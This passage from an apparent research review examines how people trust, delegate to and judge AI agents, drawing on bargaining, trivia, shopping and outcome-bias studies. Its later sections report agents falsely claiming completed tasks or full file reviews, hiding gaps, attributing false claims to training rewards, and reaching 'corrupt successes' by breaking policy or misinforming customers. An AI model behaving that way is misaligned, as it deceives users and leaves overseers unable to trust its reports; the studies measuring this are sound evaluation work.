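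A researcher could instead count overrides, cases where the user rejects or reverses the agent's action. The override rate depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose one agent makes 10 errors in 100 bookings and another makes 20 in 100, and each agent's user reverses five of the errors. Both users have an override rate of 5%, but the first reversed half of the errors and the second a quarter. Scoring overrides of correct and incorrect actions separately would help, if the researcher can determine which actions were correct. Even then, a user may keep a bad booking because the cancellation fee is too high.

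The intervention rate, or how often a person stops or corrects the agent while it works, also depends on attention. A student who is reading something else will not intervene, however little she trusts the agent. A student who is watching closely may step in to mention a preference she had forgotten, which doesn't indicate distrust. Longer tasks also give people more chances to intervene, so a rate per task and a rate per minute can rank two agents differently.

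Overrides and interventions also share a selection problem, because researchers can observe them only on tasks that people have delegated. Suppose two students each have ten bookings to make. One delegates all ten and intervenes in three, while the other delegates only the two simplest and intervenes in neither. The second student's lower intervention rate suggests that she trusts the agent more, even though she kept eight bookings for herself. Researchers should therefore report override and intervention rates together with the share of tasks delegated.

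Researchers could also build a scale from repeated choices at different odds. A researcher might tell the student that she finds the best flight 85% of the time, then vary the agent's stated success rate until she delegates. If she delegates only at 92% or above, her reluctance amounts to seven percentage points. This measure would account for differences in skill, unlike the four substitutes, but it would still combine distrust with other reasons for wanting to book the flight herself.

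### Attempts to extend the experiment to agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured weight of advice for an agent that acts. *Human aversion?* (2025) combines the measure with AI agents, but its judge is a language model that receives advice from humans and machines. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests an AI that sometimes declines to give advice, but its participants still answer first, see the AI's response and decide for themselves.

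Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) probably come closest to an adaptation in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the personal values of 121 people and showed them how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that fit the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second matched the participant's values only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons.

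When participants chose an adviser to ask about the dilemmas, they most often picked the one that matched their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices). They then chose an adviser, or none, for new tasks in each of three roles: giving advice, writing a message that they would check before it was sent, and acting for them. For these tasks, their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. They chose no adviser 12% of the time for giving advice and 38% of the time for acting.

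The design varies the role while keeping the same three advisers, a comparison that is not possible with the weight of advice. But the tasks were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of what an adviser did. The choices also show only whether people would use an adviser, not how far its output would change their judgement. The rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people distinguish between the roles, but weaker evidence of how often they would refuse a real agent.

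### Which findings could carry over

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) lists three especially robust findings about advice: judges follow better advice more, they give their own opinion too much weight, and taking independent, well-meant advice makes them more accurate. These findings depend on the procedure to different degrees.

Sensitivity to signs of quality is the finding most likely to hold for agents. Participants in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues responded to descriptions of the adviser, and people can read a description before handing over a task as easily as before reading a recommendation. Such signs may matter more with an agent, because the person cannot inspect the output before delegating. However, the 16-point difference between low and high quality measures average adjustment, and does not predict how many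 more people would delegate to the better agent.

People's preference for their own judgement may carry over in a weaker form. In the bonus experiment, fewer participants chose the algorithm when they could choose themselves instead, but two-thirds still chose it. This looks very different from an average adjustment of 39%, though the tasks differed too much to compare directly. A common explanation of egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimate better than the reasons for the adviser's. Participants in the bonus experiment had not yet made an estimate, so they had no such reasons to favour. The same is true of a student who delegates a booking before looking at any flights.

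The gain in accuracy depends more on the procedure, because it comes largely from combining two estimates whose errors partly cancel. If the true distance is 260, a judge who says 200 and hears 300 can settle on 250 and be off by only 10, whereas adopting the advice would leave an error of 40. Combining can help even when the adviser is much better. If the adviser's error variance is 1 and the judge's is 3, the best combination has an error variance of 0.75. Handing a task to a more accurate agent can still improve the result, but the person's own knowledge no longer contributes to it.

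Schultze and colleagues also found that people can learn from advice. Participants who received it made better first estimates on later problems of the same type, particularly when the advice was good. An agent that reports only "flight booked" gives the student much less to learn from than one that shows her the fares it compared.

It is harder to judge whether the preference for algorithms extends to agents. It could well, because it appeared when participants chose whose estimate would count before seeing it, and Himmelstein and Budescu traced it to the decision to adopt advice outright. But choosing a source and revising an estimate can produce different results. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two forecasting experiments in which people tended to choose advisers that combined human and algorithmic input when these were available,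 but the source they chose made no difference to how they revised their forecasts.

The procedure can even reverse a result. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, examined why earlier studies disagreed about whether feedback on outcomes turns people against algorithms. Studies that found it did had asked participants to choose between human and algorithmic forecasts, while studies that found the opposite had given them advice. The two groups also used different forecasting tasks. When they used the choice procedure with the kind of task used in the advice studies, the disagreement disappeared. Delegating to an agent is also a choice between sources, so experiments in which people choose are probably a better guide to it than the weight of advice.

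## The same AI as adviser and as delegate

If people take advice from one system but refuse to let another act for them, the difference may be due to the systems rather than the roles. Researchers can rule this out by offering people the same AI in both roles and comparing adoption with delegation. *Adoption* means accepting a particular output after seeing it, as when a student reads about a recommended flight and books it. *Delegation* means giving a system authority to act before anyone knows its output, as when the student tells an agent to buy a ticket.

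### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and knew only what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. Because players valued the colours differently, a good swap left both sides better off. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they had gained.

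Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

- The Advisor recommends an offer or a reply and gives a reason. The player can submit it or change it.
- The Coach comments on a move that the player has already drafted.
- The Delegate makes the move itself. The player can read its reasons but cannot stop or change the move.

All three members of a group had the same kind of help in a given game, and each decided on every turn whether to use it.

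When asked which kind of AI they would want if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. These answers suggest much more resistance to delegating than the same people showed during the games. They used the AI for 54.9% of their offers when it was an Advisor and for 48.5% when it was a Delegate. For replies to other players' offers, the shares were 28.5% and 26.4%.

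In the survey, people named a single favourite, so a slight preference for the Advisor over the Delegate counted as much as a strong one. During a game, they chose between the help on offer and playing alone. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how often people would delegate when nobody offers them an adviser.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the largest possible joint gain each group achieved. Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment, had averaged 54%. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, the Coach by 2.6 and the Advisor by 0.6. Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but correcting for testing three kinds of help raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10. The tests also compare each kind of help with the earlier groups, not with the other kinds, so they are only suggestive evidence that delegating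 works better than taking advice.

The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Groups with the Delegate reached an estimated score of about 62%, higher than the 59.5% for simulated groups of only AI players, even though people used the Delegate for only about half of their offers. Either people and the AI complemented each other or luck inflated the estimate.

### Did people spoil good advice?

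Zhu and colleagues explain this by a "human filter", meaning that people altered or ignored the good trades the AI proposed. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. When they did change it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger (49% against 37%). Such changes can do more harm than good, as the success model above shows. Only about 30% of players revised an offer after hearing from the Coach, and they kept their first decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite.

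The value of the completed trades supports this explanation only in part.

| Kind of help available | Average joint gain per trade, AI-assisted offers | Average joint gain per trade, players' own offers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

AI-assisted offers led to better trades than unassisted ones in all three rows, though the difference was statistically significant only with the Advisor. AI-assisted trades were nearly as good with the Advisor as with the Delegate, which suggests that people's edits did not cause most of the difference in gains between the two. The gap was larger for offers that players made without help. If these had been as good in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games, about 85% of the difference in average gain per trade would have disappeared. Players also used the Advisor for more of their offers than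 the Delegate, so the lower gains in the Advisor games were not due to players ignoring the AI more often.

People's own offers were better when a Delegate was available, but the reason is unclear. The Delegate's bolder offers may have improved trading for the whole group. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that skilled bargainers chose to play unaided in the Delegate games, which would raise the average for unaided offers. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the Advisor games had about as many good AI-assisted trades, yet players' own offers did not improve in those games.

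Time pressure may also have contributed. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took about ten seconds to respond. With the Advisor or the Coach, players then had to read the response and decide what to do, whereas the Delegate made the move itself.

The game also favoured delegation more than many real tasks do, because the AI bargained better than people. If it had bargained worse, the same edits might have helped. Value gained in one short game is also a narrow measure of success. Players tended towards small, even swaps, which Zhu and colleagues think may signal fairness and build trust. That could help colleagues who negotiate repeatedly much more than it helps strangers who trade for nine turns.

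### Muting a teammate and still asking its opinion

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of reliance in a trivia tournament. In 24 games played by 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, the researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. Each team had up to three people and two AIs, and the games alternated between two types of question.

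In a *tossup*, a moderator reads out progressively easier clues, and any player can interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earns ten points. A wrong one before the end of the question loses five and bars the whole team from answering. The AI teammates interrupt on their own, so the people on the team don't see an answer until it counts. They can only control an AI by *muting* it at the start of a game or between questions, which stops it from answering tossups for the rest of that game. Leaving an AI active is therefore a form of delegation, which the team can end by muting it.

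A team that gets a tossup right earns a three-part *bonus* question. For each part, the people on the team first agree on an answer. They then see both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and settle on a final answer. Adoption is measured by comparing the team's final answer with its first.

In one game, an AI interrupted an early clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and someone immediately asked to mute the AI. A muted AI still shows its teammates suggestions on bonus questions, an arrangement that can make sense given the scoring, though it may sound inconsistent.

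Suppose an AI is right 30% of the time, the bottom of the range among the tournament's agents. In a hundred early answers to tossups it earns 300 points and loses 350, so the team is better off muting it. On bonus questions the same AI costs nothing as long as the team recognises its mistakes, and some of its 30 right answers will be ones the team did not know. Even a fairly good AI can be worth muting. One that is right 70% of the time averages 5.5 points per tossup, which is a bad deal for a team that would average 6 without it. (These sums ignore the bonus question that a correct tossup earns.)

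Unlike bonus questions, tossups also require knowing when one has heard enough to answer. A team can reasonably think that an AI knows a lot but interrupts too early. In Lee and See's terms, the team's trust then has high functional specificity.

Teams mostly muted AIs for performing badly, and an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. To judge the teams' timing, Gor and colleagues worked out with hindsight when muting would have gained the most points. Only 9% of mutings came at the best time, while 73% came late, when the AI might already have lost the team points. The 18% that came early missed the best time by more, almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty.

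Teams were bound to mute some AIs late, because they learned that an AI was unreliable by watching it fail. Perfect timing would have required the hindsight to mute it before its first mistake. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams still scored more than they would have by never muting, and that those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect timing. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that its AIs would have won.

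The teams generally judged well when to adopt an AI's answer. Their first answers to bonus questions were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. But when one AI agreed with the team's own wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct one in 64.5% of cases. These figures come from the preprint. In the version Gor and colleagues published in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, the three error rates are 1.5%, 3.7% and 60.7%.

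Teams made few mistakes about individual answers but mistimed 91% of mutings. That percentage may exaggerate how much worse people are at delegating than at adopting suggestions, because a mistimed muting may have done no harm if the AI stayed silent in the meantime, and the figure leaves out every AI that a team was right never to mute. The more important difference is how much of the game a mistake affects. A team that wrongly rejects a suggestion loses at most one part of a bonus question, while a team that wrongly mutes an AI loses its help on every remaining tossup of the game.

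In the tournament, an AI stayed active unless somebody muted it, so some of what counts as delegation may have been inattention. To delegate in the bargaining game, people had to choose the Delegate on each turn. Comparing how often people delegated in the two studies would partly measure this difference in design.

### What the shopper is told, and what the adviser values

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) describes an experiment in which 72 people completed three tasks in a mock online shop with a chat assistant. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products and settings. In others it put the product in the cart, chose the shipping and applied any available coupon. Participants could undo or change these actions. One group saw only brief statements from the assistant, while the other also saw a preview of its actions and a short reason.

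When the assistant gave only brief statements, people trusted it less when it acted than when it recommended, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control, by 0.61 points, and more uneasy, by 0.75, although they finished about 26 seconds faster on tasks that otherwise took around three minutes. When the assistant gave previews and reasons, the model estimates suggest that people trusted it about 0.6 points more when it acted, and felt about equally in control whether it acted or recommended. They still felt more uneasy when it acted.

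The exact figures may be unreliable, because the article gives an average transparency rating of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5. If the pattern is real, though, people's trust in an AI that acts depends on what they know about the action, and acting does not automatically lower that trust. Part of their unease seems to come from having something else act for them.

The odds of participants overriding the assistant were also about three times as high when it acted. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because someone who dislikes a recommendation can ignore it without overriding anything. The study counted an override when a participant reversed a choice the assistant had made, such as by removing a product or coupon. Eye tracking measured more directly how people checked the assistant's work. After it acted, those who had seen a preview and a reason looked at the updated cart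 or controls about a third of a second sooner.

The shop took no money and every action was reversible, so the experiment is weak evidence about purchases that people cannot cancel. The choices in the study by Park and colleagues had no real consequences either. But its participants considered the same six tasks for advice and for action, including responding to a conflict with someone close and screening job candidates, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain why refusals rose from 12% for advice to 38% for action. People refused 27% of the time when the AI would draft a message that they could check before sending, but those tasks were different, so the apparent steady rise from advice to drafting to action is less certain than the difference between advice and action.

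Refusals to let an AI act were about as common for personal messages (37%) as for decisions that affected other people (40%). When people did let an adviser act, they chose each of the three about equally often, whether or not its decisions and reasons had matched their values. If people had refused mainly because they expected an adviser to decide against their values, those who accepted one should have favoured the adviser that matched them best. However, the data are still compatible with a preference of around ten percentage points for the best match, and participants had not seen how any adviser would handle the new tasks.

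### Keeping a little control

People can also keep part of the authority over an output, which lies between adoption and delegation. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who can make only small changes to a forecast has handed over most of the decision, but can still correct what looks like a small error.

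The result matters for the bargaining game because a small change to an offer can do only a little damage. If the ability to alter a Delegate's offers by one chip made players comfortable with it, they would keep most of the value of its proposals. The players who edited the Advisor's offers reduced them by only about half a chip on average, though individual edits were probably much larger in both directions.

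A student could similarly let an agent choose a flight but keep the right to move the departure by a day. In an email, a small edit can matter more than a large one, so limiting the size of the student's edits doesn't limit the damage they can do or guarantee that the student can fix what matters.

### Comparisons across many studies

Few experiments have held the AI constant, so reviewers also compare advisory and acting systems across separate studies. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl called the two roles *advisory* and *performative* in a 2020 review of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject algorithms. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) adopt this distinction in *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, with over 119,000 people in total. They expected people to accept performative AI less readily because it reduces their sense of autonomy and can seem to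 replace them rather than complement them. The AI's role significantly influenced acceptance, as did its capability, breadth of expertise and human likeness. Overall, they found that people were slightly reluctant to accept AI, but that this reluctance has been decreasing.

They also examined human involvement, meaning how much the user takes part in or oversees the AI's work. In their theory, involvement is a drawback for someone who sees the AI as a tool, since a robot vacuum cleaner that needs a manual schedule saves less work than one that finds its own way, but it is a way of staying in control for someone who sees the AI as an agent. This fits the bargaining game, where people who preferred the Delegate valued having less to think about and those who preferred the Advisor valued keeping control.

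This kind of evidence is hard to apply to the choice between an adviser and an agent, partly because Li and colleagues define acceptance as a positive response to AI as a substitute for a human in the same task. Suppose a patient would take advice as readily from an AI as from a doctor, but would be equally reluctant to let either decide for her. Her acceptance of AI relative to a human would be the same in both roles, although the role clearly matters to her.

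The other is that studies of the two roles may involve different tasks. If most advisory systems in the literature make forecasts and most performative ones drive cars or treat patients, an apparent effect of role could be an effect of danger. Meta-analyses can adjust for such differences only as far as the original studies allow. Other recent meta-analyses divide the literature differently. According to a comparison by Li and colleagues, Qin and colleagues analysed 442 effect sizes by how capable people think the AI is and how much they think the task calls for personal treatment, while Zehnle and colleagues analysed 440 by the label given to the AI, the context and the date. Either set of factors could overlap with role. An email in a student's own name probably calls for more personal treatment than a comparison of salaries, and that alone might make people resist an AI that writes it.

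### Distrust, or a wish to keep control?

People who take an AI's advice but won't let it act may doubt that it will do well, or they may want to make the decision themselves. They may also choose advice simply because it leaves them more options. In the bargaining game, anyone could get the Delegate's performance by submitting all of the Advisor's recommendations unchanged, but they could also refuse any that looked wrong. Choosing the Advisor was therefore sensible even for people who thought highly of the AI and didn't care about deciding for themselves, unless the extra time and effort bothered them.

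These explanations differ in what should make people more willing to delegate:

| Reason for keeping the decision | What should make people delegate more |
|---|---|
| They doubt the AI's performance | Evidence that the AI performs well |
| They expect their own refusals to improve the result | Evidence that their refusals make it worse |
| They want to decide for themselves | Neither kind of evidence |

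Zhu and colleagues favour algorithm aversion as the simplest explanation of their results, and call people's willingness to give up some gains to stay in charge a "control premium". They argue that other accounts do not explain why people would prefer to be able to override a superior system. But they deliberately omitted from the instructions the fact that the AI was better than people at the game. Players who did not know this could reasonably expect their corrections to help, so their preference for the Advisor does not show that they would knowingly give up gains to keep control.

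Players' comments suggest that both a wish for control and distrust of AI influenced their choices. One who preferred the Advisor liked that "I still have full control", while one who wanted no AI wrote "I don't trust AI bots". Those who wanted no AI were also the least confident beforehand that they would play well, so confidence in their own ability is unlikely to explain their refusal. Trust in AI before the game predicted how much people used each kind of help, with a correlation of about 0.25. There is no sign that it predicted use of the Delegate more strongly than use of the Advisor, as it should have if distrust were a particular obstacle to delegating.

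In the trivia tournament, doubts about performance seem to explain more than a wish for control does. The teams wanted to win, they could see when an AI answered wrongly, and they muted it less when it had been doing well. Experts competing for points may care less about who gives the answer than someone apologising to a friend cares about who makes the apology. The study by Park and colleagues and the lasting unease in the shopping experiment fit a wish for control better, but neither study can separate that wish from worry about actions that participants had not seen or could not predict.

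Both motives probably matter, in proportions that vary with the task. To separate them, researchers could let people use an adviser for a while, then show them what they earned and what they would have earned by accepting every recommendation. Participants would then state how much they would need to be paid to switch to a delegate that acts on the same recommendations. Those who still ask for payment after learning that their own changes lowered their earnings, and who expect this to continue, are putting a price on making the decision themselves.

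## Judging an agent by its results when its steps go unseen

People who hand a task to an AI often have little evidence of how well it did. A student who takes an assistant's advice on twenty questions and later learns the answers has twenty chances to see whether it deserves her trust. If she gives it one task with twenty steps, she may see only the result. If each step is right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the task, the assistant succeeds at about 67% of such tasks. When it fails, the result alone rarely shows which step went wrong.

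Pochampally and colleagues point out that when an agent sends emails or changes files, its user must judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether its output is correct.

### Good results and good steps

Suppose the student asks an agent to book her a flight home, and tells it to check her exam timetable before paying. There are four possibilities:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
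| Sound steps | The agent checks the timetable and books a flight after her last exam | The agent checks the timetable and books, then the university moves the exam |
| Unsound steps | The agent books without checking, and the flight happens to leave after the exam | The agent books without checking, and the flight leaves during the exam |

The student can tell whether the booking turned out well, but usually not whether the agent was careful. If she never uses the agent again, a lucky booking serves her as well as a careful one. If she is deciding whether to delegate next term's booking, the agent's care matters more, because the exams will fall on other dates and a careless agent may not be lucky again.

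*AgentLens* (2026), which scores the steps of software-engineering agents, calls a successful run with poor steps a "Lucky Pass". It also identifies failed runs whose steps stay close to those of known good solutions. In its evaluation on 47 tasks, a randomly chosen successful run would score higher on its steps than a randomly chosen failed run about 77% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so a run's result is some evidence of how good its steps were, but it is far from reliable.

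### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds no information about how good the decision was. It differs from hindsight bias, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes as changing one's estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning what happened. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told participants the odds the decision-maker had faced, to separate the two biases.

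In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. When the researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings, seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

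The original sample was tiny, but the effect has held up in larger ones. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 participants. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, respondents gave the bypass decision an average rating of 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had inside information. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

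Their last experiment, which comes closest to delegation, had 111 students imagine that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was half red, and the proportions in the other were unknown. Participants said whether they would let the classmate make two further choices, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5. They then read how the classmate's first two choices had turned out and answered again. After two wins, 18 of 56 participants became more willing to let the classmate decide, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 less. The other 67 did not change their minds.

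In half the versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won, yet participants became less willing to delegate to the loser. The bias affected whether they would let someone else decide, although the choice was hypothetical and the delegate was a person, not an AI.

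### Feedback on results and trust in AI

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran judge-advisor experiments in which 1,511 people predicted, with advice from an AI, whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Some participants received explanations of the AI's predictions, some learned the actual outcome after each couple, and some received both or neither. Outcome feedback increased the weight people gave the AI's advice more, and more reliably, than explanations did, but it improved their predictions only slightly.

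One reason was that feedback also led some people to move their own predictions past the AI's or away from it. If they had followed the AI on one couple and it proved less accurate than their own first prediction, they trusted it much less on later couples and often went against its advice. This may partly be outcome bias. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of wanting a second date, the participant had said 40%, and 70% is the best possible estimate. In 30% of such cases they won't want one, and the participant's worse prediction will look better. But participants did not know the true chances, so it was reasonable for them to learn something from each outcome.

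Feedback can also change which adviser people trust. In an experiment from *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who learned the outcome of every trial gave their highest trust ratings to an "anti-bias" adviser and their lowest to one that shared their biases. Participants without feedback ranked the advisers very differently.

Comparable experiments on agents that act seem to be lacking. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of language-model agents as daily assistants, found that involving users in the work did not reliably calibrate their trust, but it did not test feedback on results. The speed-dating participants could also compare the AI's predictions with their own first predictions, whereas a student whose agent books a bad flight can lose trust in it without knowing whether she would have done better.

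### What results can teach

Results are easy to observe, since the student can find out whether her flight clashes with an exam without reading a log of the agent's steps. Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable to use the outcome in judging a decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, or when the judge wants to learn the odds for similar decisions in future. Both conditions usually hold for the user of an agent. The experiments on outcome bias therefore don't show that she is wrong to judge the agent by its results, though she may well conclude too much from a few of them.

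How much the student should infer from her agent's results depends on how differently good and bad agents perform. Suppose a careful agent succeeds in 90% of runs and a careless one in 70%, and she does not know which she has. Each success is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times as likely with the careful agent. If the runs are independent, five successes in a row favour the careful agent by 1.29⁵, or about 3.5 to 1. If she started from even odds, she should be 78% confident that her agent is the careful one.

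Now suppose she can see the steps. The careless agent skips a required check in half its runs, and the careful one in 5%. A run without a skipped check is 1.9 times as likely with the careful agent (0.95/0.5), so five such runs are about 25 times as likely (1.9⁵). Her confidence that the agent is the careful one should rise to 96%.

| What the student observes | Odds in favour of the careful agent |
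|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 runs | 3.5 to 1 |
| 18 successes in 20 runs | 10 to 1 |
| 45 successes in 50 runs | 340 to 1 |
| 5 runs, and she can see that none skipped the check | 25 to 1 |
| 5 runs, and she sees no skipped check but would notice only half of them | 3.7 to 1 |

Over many runs, an agent's results show how good it is. This helps a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day more than a student who uses one to book four flights a year. Learning from results also takes longer if the tasks vary or the developer keeps updating the agent.

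A failure is three times as likely with the careless agent, so it cancels out the evidence from more than four successes. A sharp drop in trust after one failure can therefore be sensible, even though it looks like an overreaction.

Seeing the steps helps less if the student misses some of the skipped checks. If she notices only half of them, five runs that look clean are hardly better evidence than five successes. It also helps less if good agents skip the check almost as often as bad ones. If the careful agent skipped it in 40% of runs, five clean runs would favour that agent by only 2.5 to 1, which is weaker evidence than five successes.

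The two kinds of evidence can also overlap, in which case the student cannot multiply 3.5 by 25. Suppose the check accounts for the whole difference between the agents, and either agent succeeds 92% of the time with it and 48% without it. These figures reproduce the overall success rates of 90% and 70%. Once she knows whether the agent made the check, she learns nothing more from the result about which agent she has.

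*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) addresses the opposite question, whether scoring an agent's steps adds anything once the outcome and cost are known. In the study, AI judges scored runs of agents that wrote software tests. Scores from four small judges added nothing detectable, but scores from a larger judge of the same runs did add information. Telling a judge the outcome substantially changed how well its scores separated good runs from bad, while withholding all the raw output of the agent's tools had little effect. An AI judge's process score may therefore depend less on the steps than the term suggests.

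### When the agent reports its own result

So far, the student has known whether each run succeeded, but often she knows only what the agent tells her. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program had checked whether the database ended up in the right state. In 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed the request. An agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database showed none.

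Since the agents usually succeeded, false claims were much less common as a share of all conversations, at about 6%. Their main harm is that they limit what the student can learn from her agents' reports. Suppose both agents report 45% of their failures as successes. The careful agent then reports success in 94.5% of runs and the careless one in 83.5%. Five reported successes are only 1.9 times as likely to come from the careful agent as from the careless one, compared with 3.5 times for five real successes. If both agents always reported success, their reports wouldn't help her tell them apart.

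In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. Advani cautions that this was one domain with 15 such cases, and that other differences between the domains might explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason for the student to look for the booking on the airline's website instead of relying on the agent's message.

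Asking another AI to check may not help much. Advani gave five language models records of the conversations and asked them whether the agent had finished the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to judge the task finished when the agent's closing message was confident. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of labelled examples, scored about 0.83. If a person could review 10% of the conversations, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language model's selection. Half of the conversations the classifier picked would be false alarms. The language models tested dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

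An agent can also misreport how thoroughly it worked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release, and to report what they had covered. The researchers then checked the agents' action traces, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Depending on the model, agents misled the reader in one of these ways in 59% (Claude Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of their incomplete reviews.

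Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew to look further. Agents opened more files when they were required to divide the work among subagents, which each handle a part of it. When a review was still incomplete, however, at least 83% of each model's reports concealed the gap. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably overstate how often agents misreport everyday work.

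An agent can give a false report without meaning to deceive. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, suggests that an agent may misjudge the state of its task, or may report success by default when it ends a run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected as overstatements of success. In some of these, the agent drew a broader conclusion than its limited test supported. For example, one agent reported that a program "should start normally" although its test had never run the program's actual services.

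Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards convincing reports without reliably checking whether the agent did the work. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the remedy may not work on tasks that are possible but long and tedious.

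### Success by a forbidden route

An agent may also reach the right result by breaking a rule. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rescored three agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks normally scored only on whether the agent reached the right result. Their stricter scoring also required the agent to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, claim only actions it had taken, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a right result that fails any of these six checks a *corrupt success*.

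| Model and task | Success rate, result only | Success rate, all checks passed | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi when only results counted, but lower under the stricter standard. A company that chose between them by success rate would have picked the agent that broke more rules. Consistency scores also fell. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the checks.

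An AI judge applied these checks, but the researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model. The label "corrupt" is more open to objection, because it covers very different faults. Actions that broke policy made up only 24–35% of the errors in those cases. Many others were false statements, such as describing a rule that did not exist. Customers have good reason to object to being misinformed, but an agent that misinforms them has not necessarily reached its goal by a forbidden route. The score also treats every violation as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

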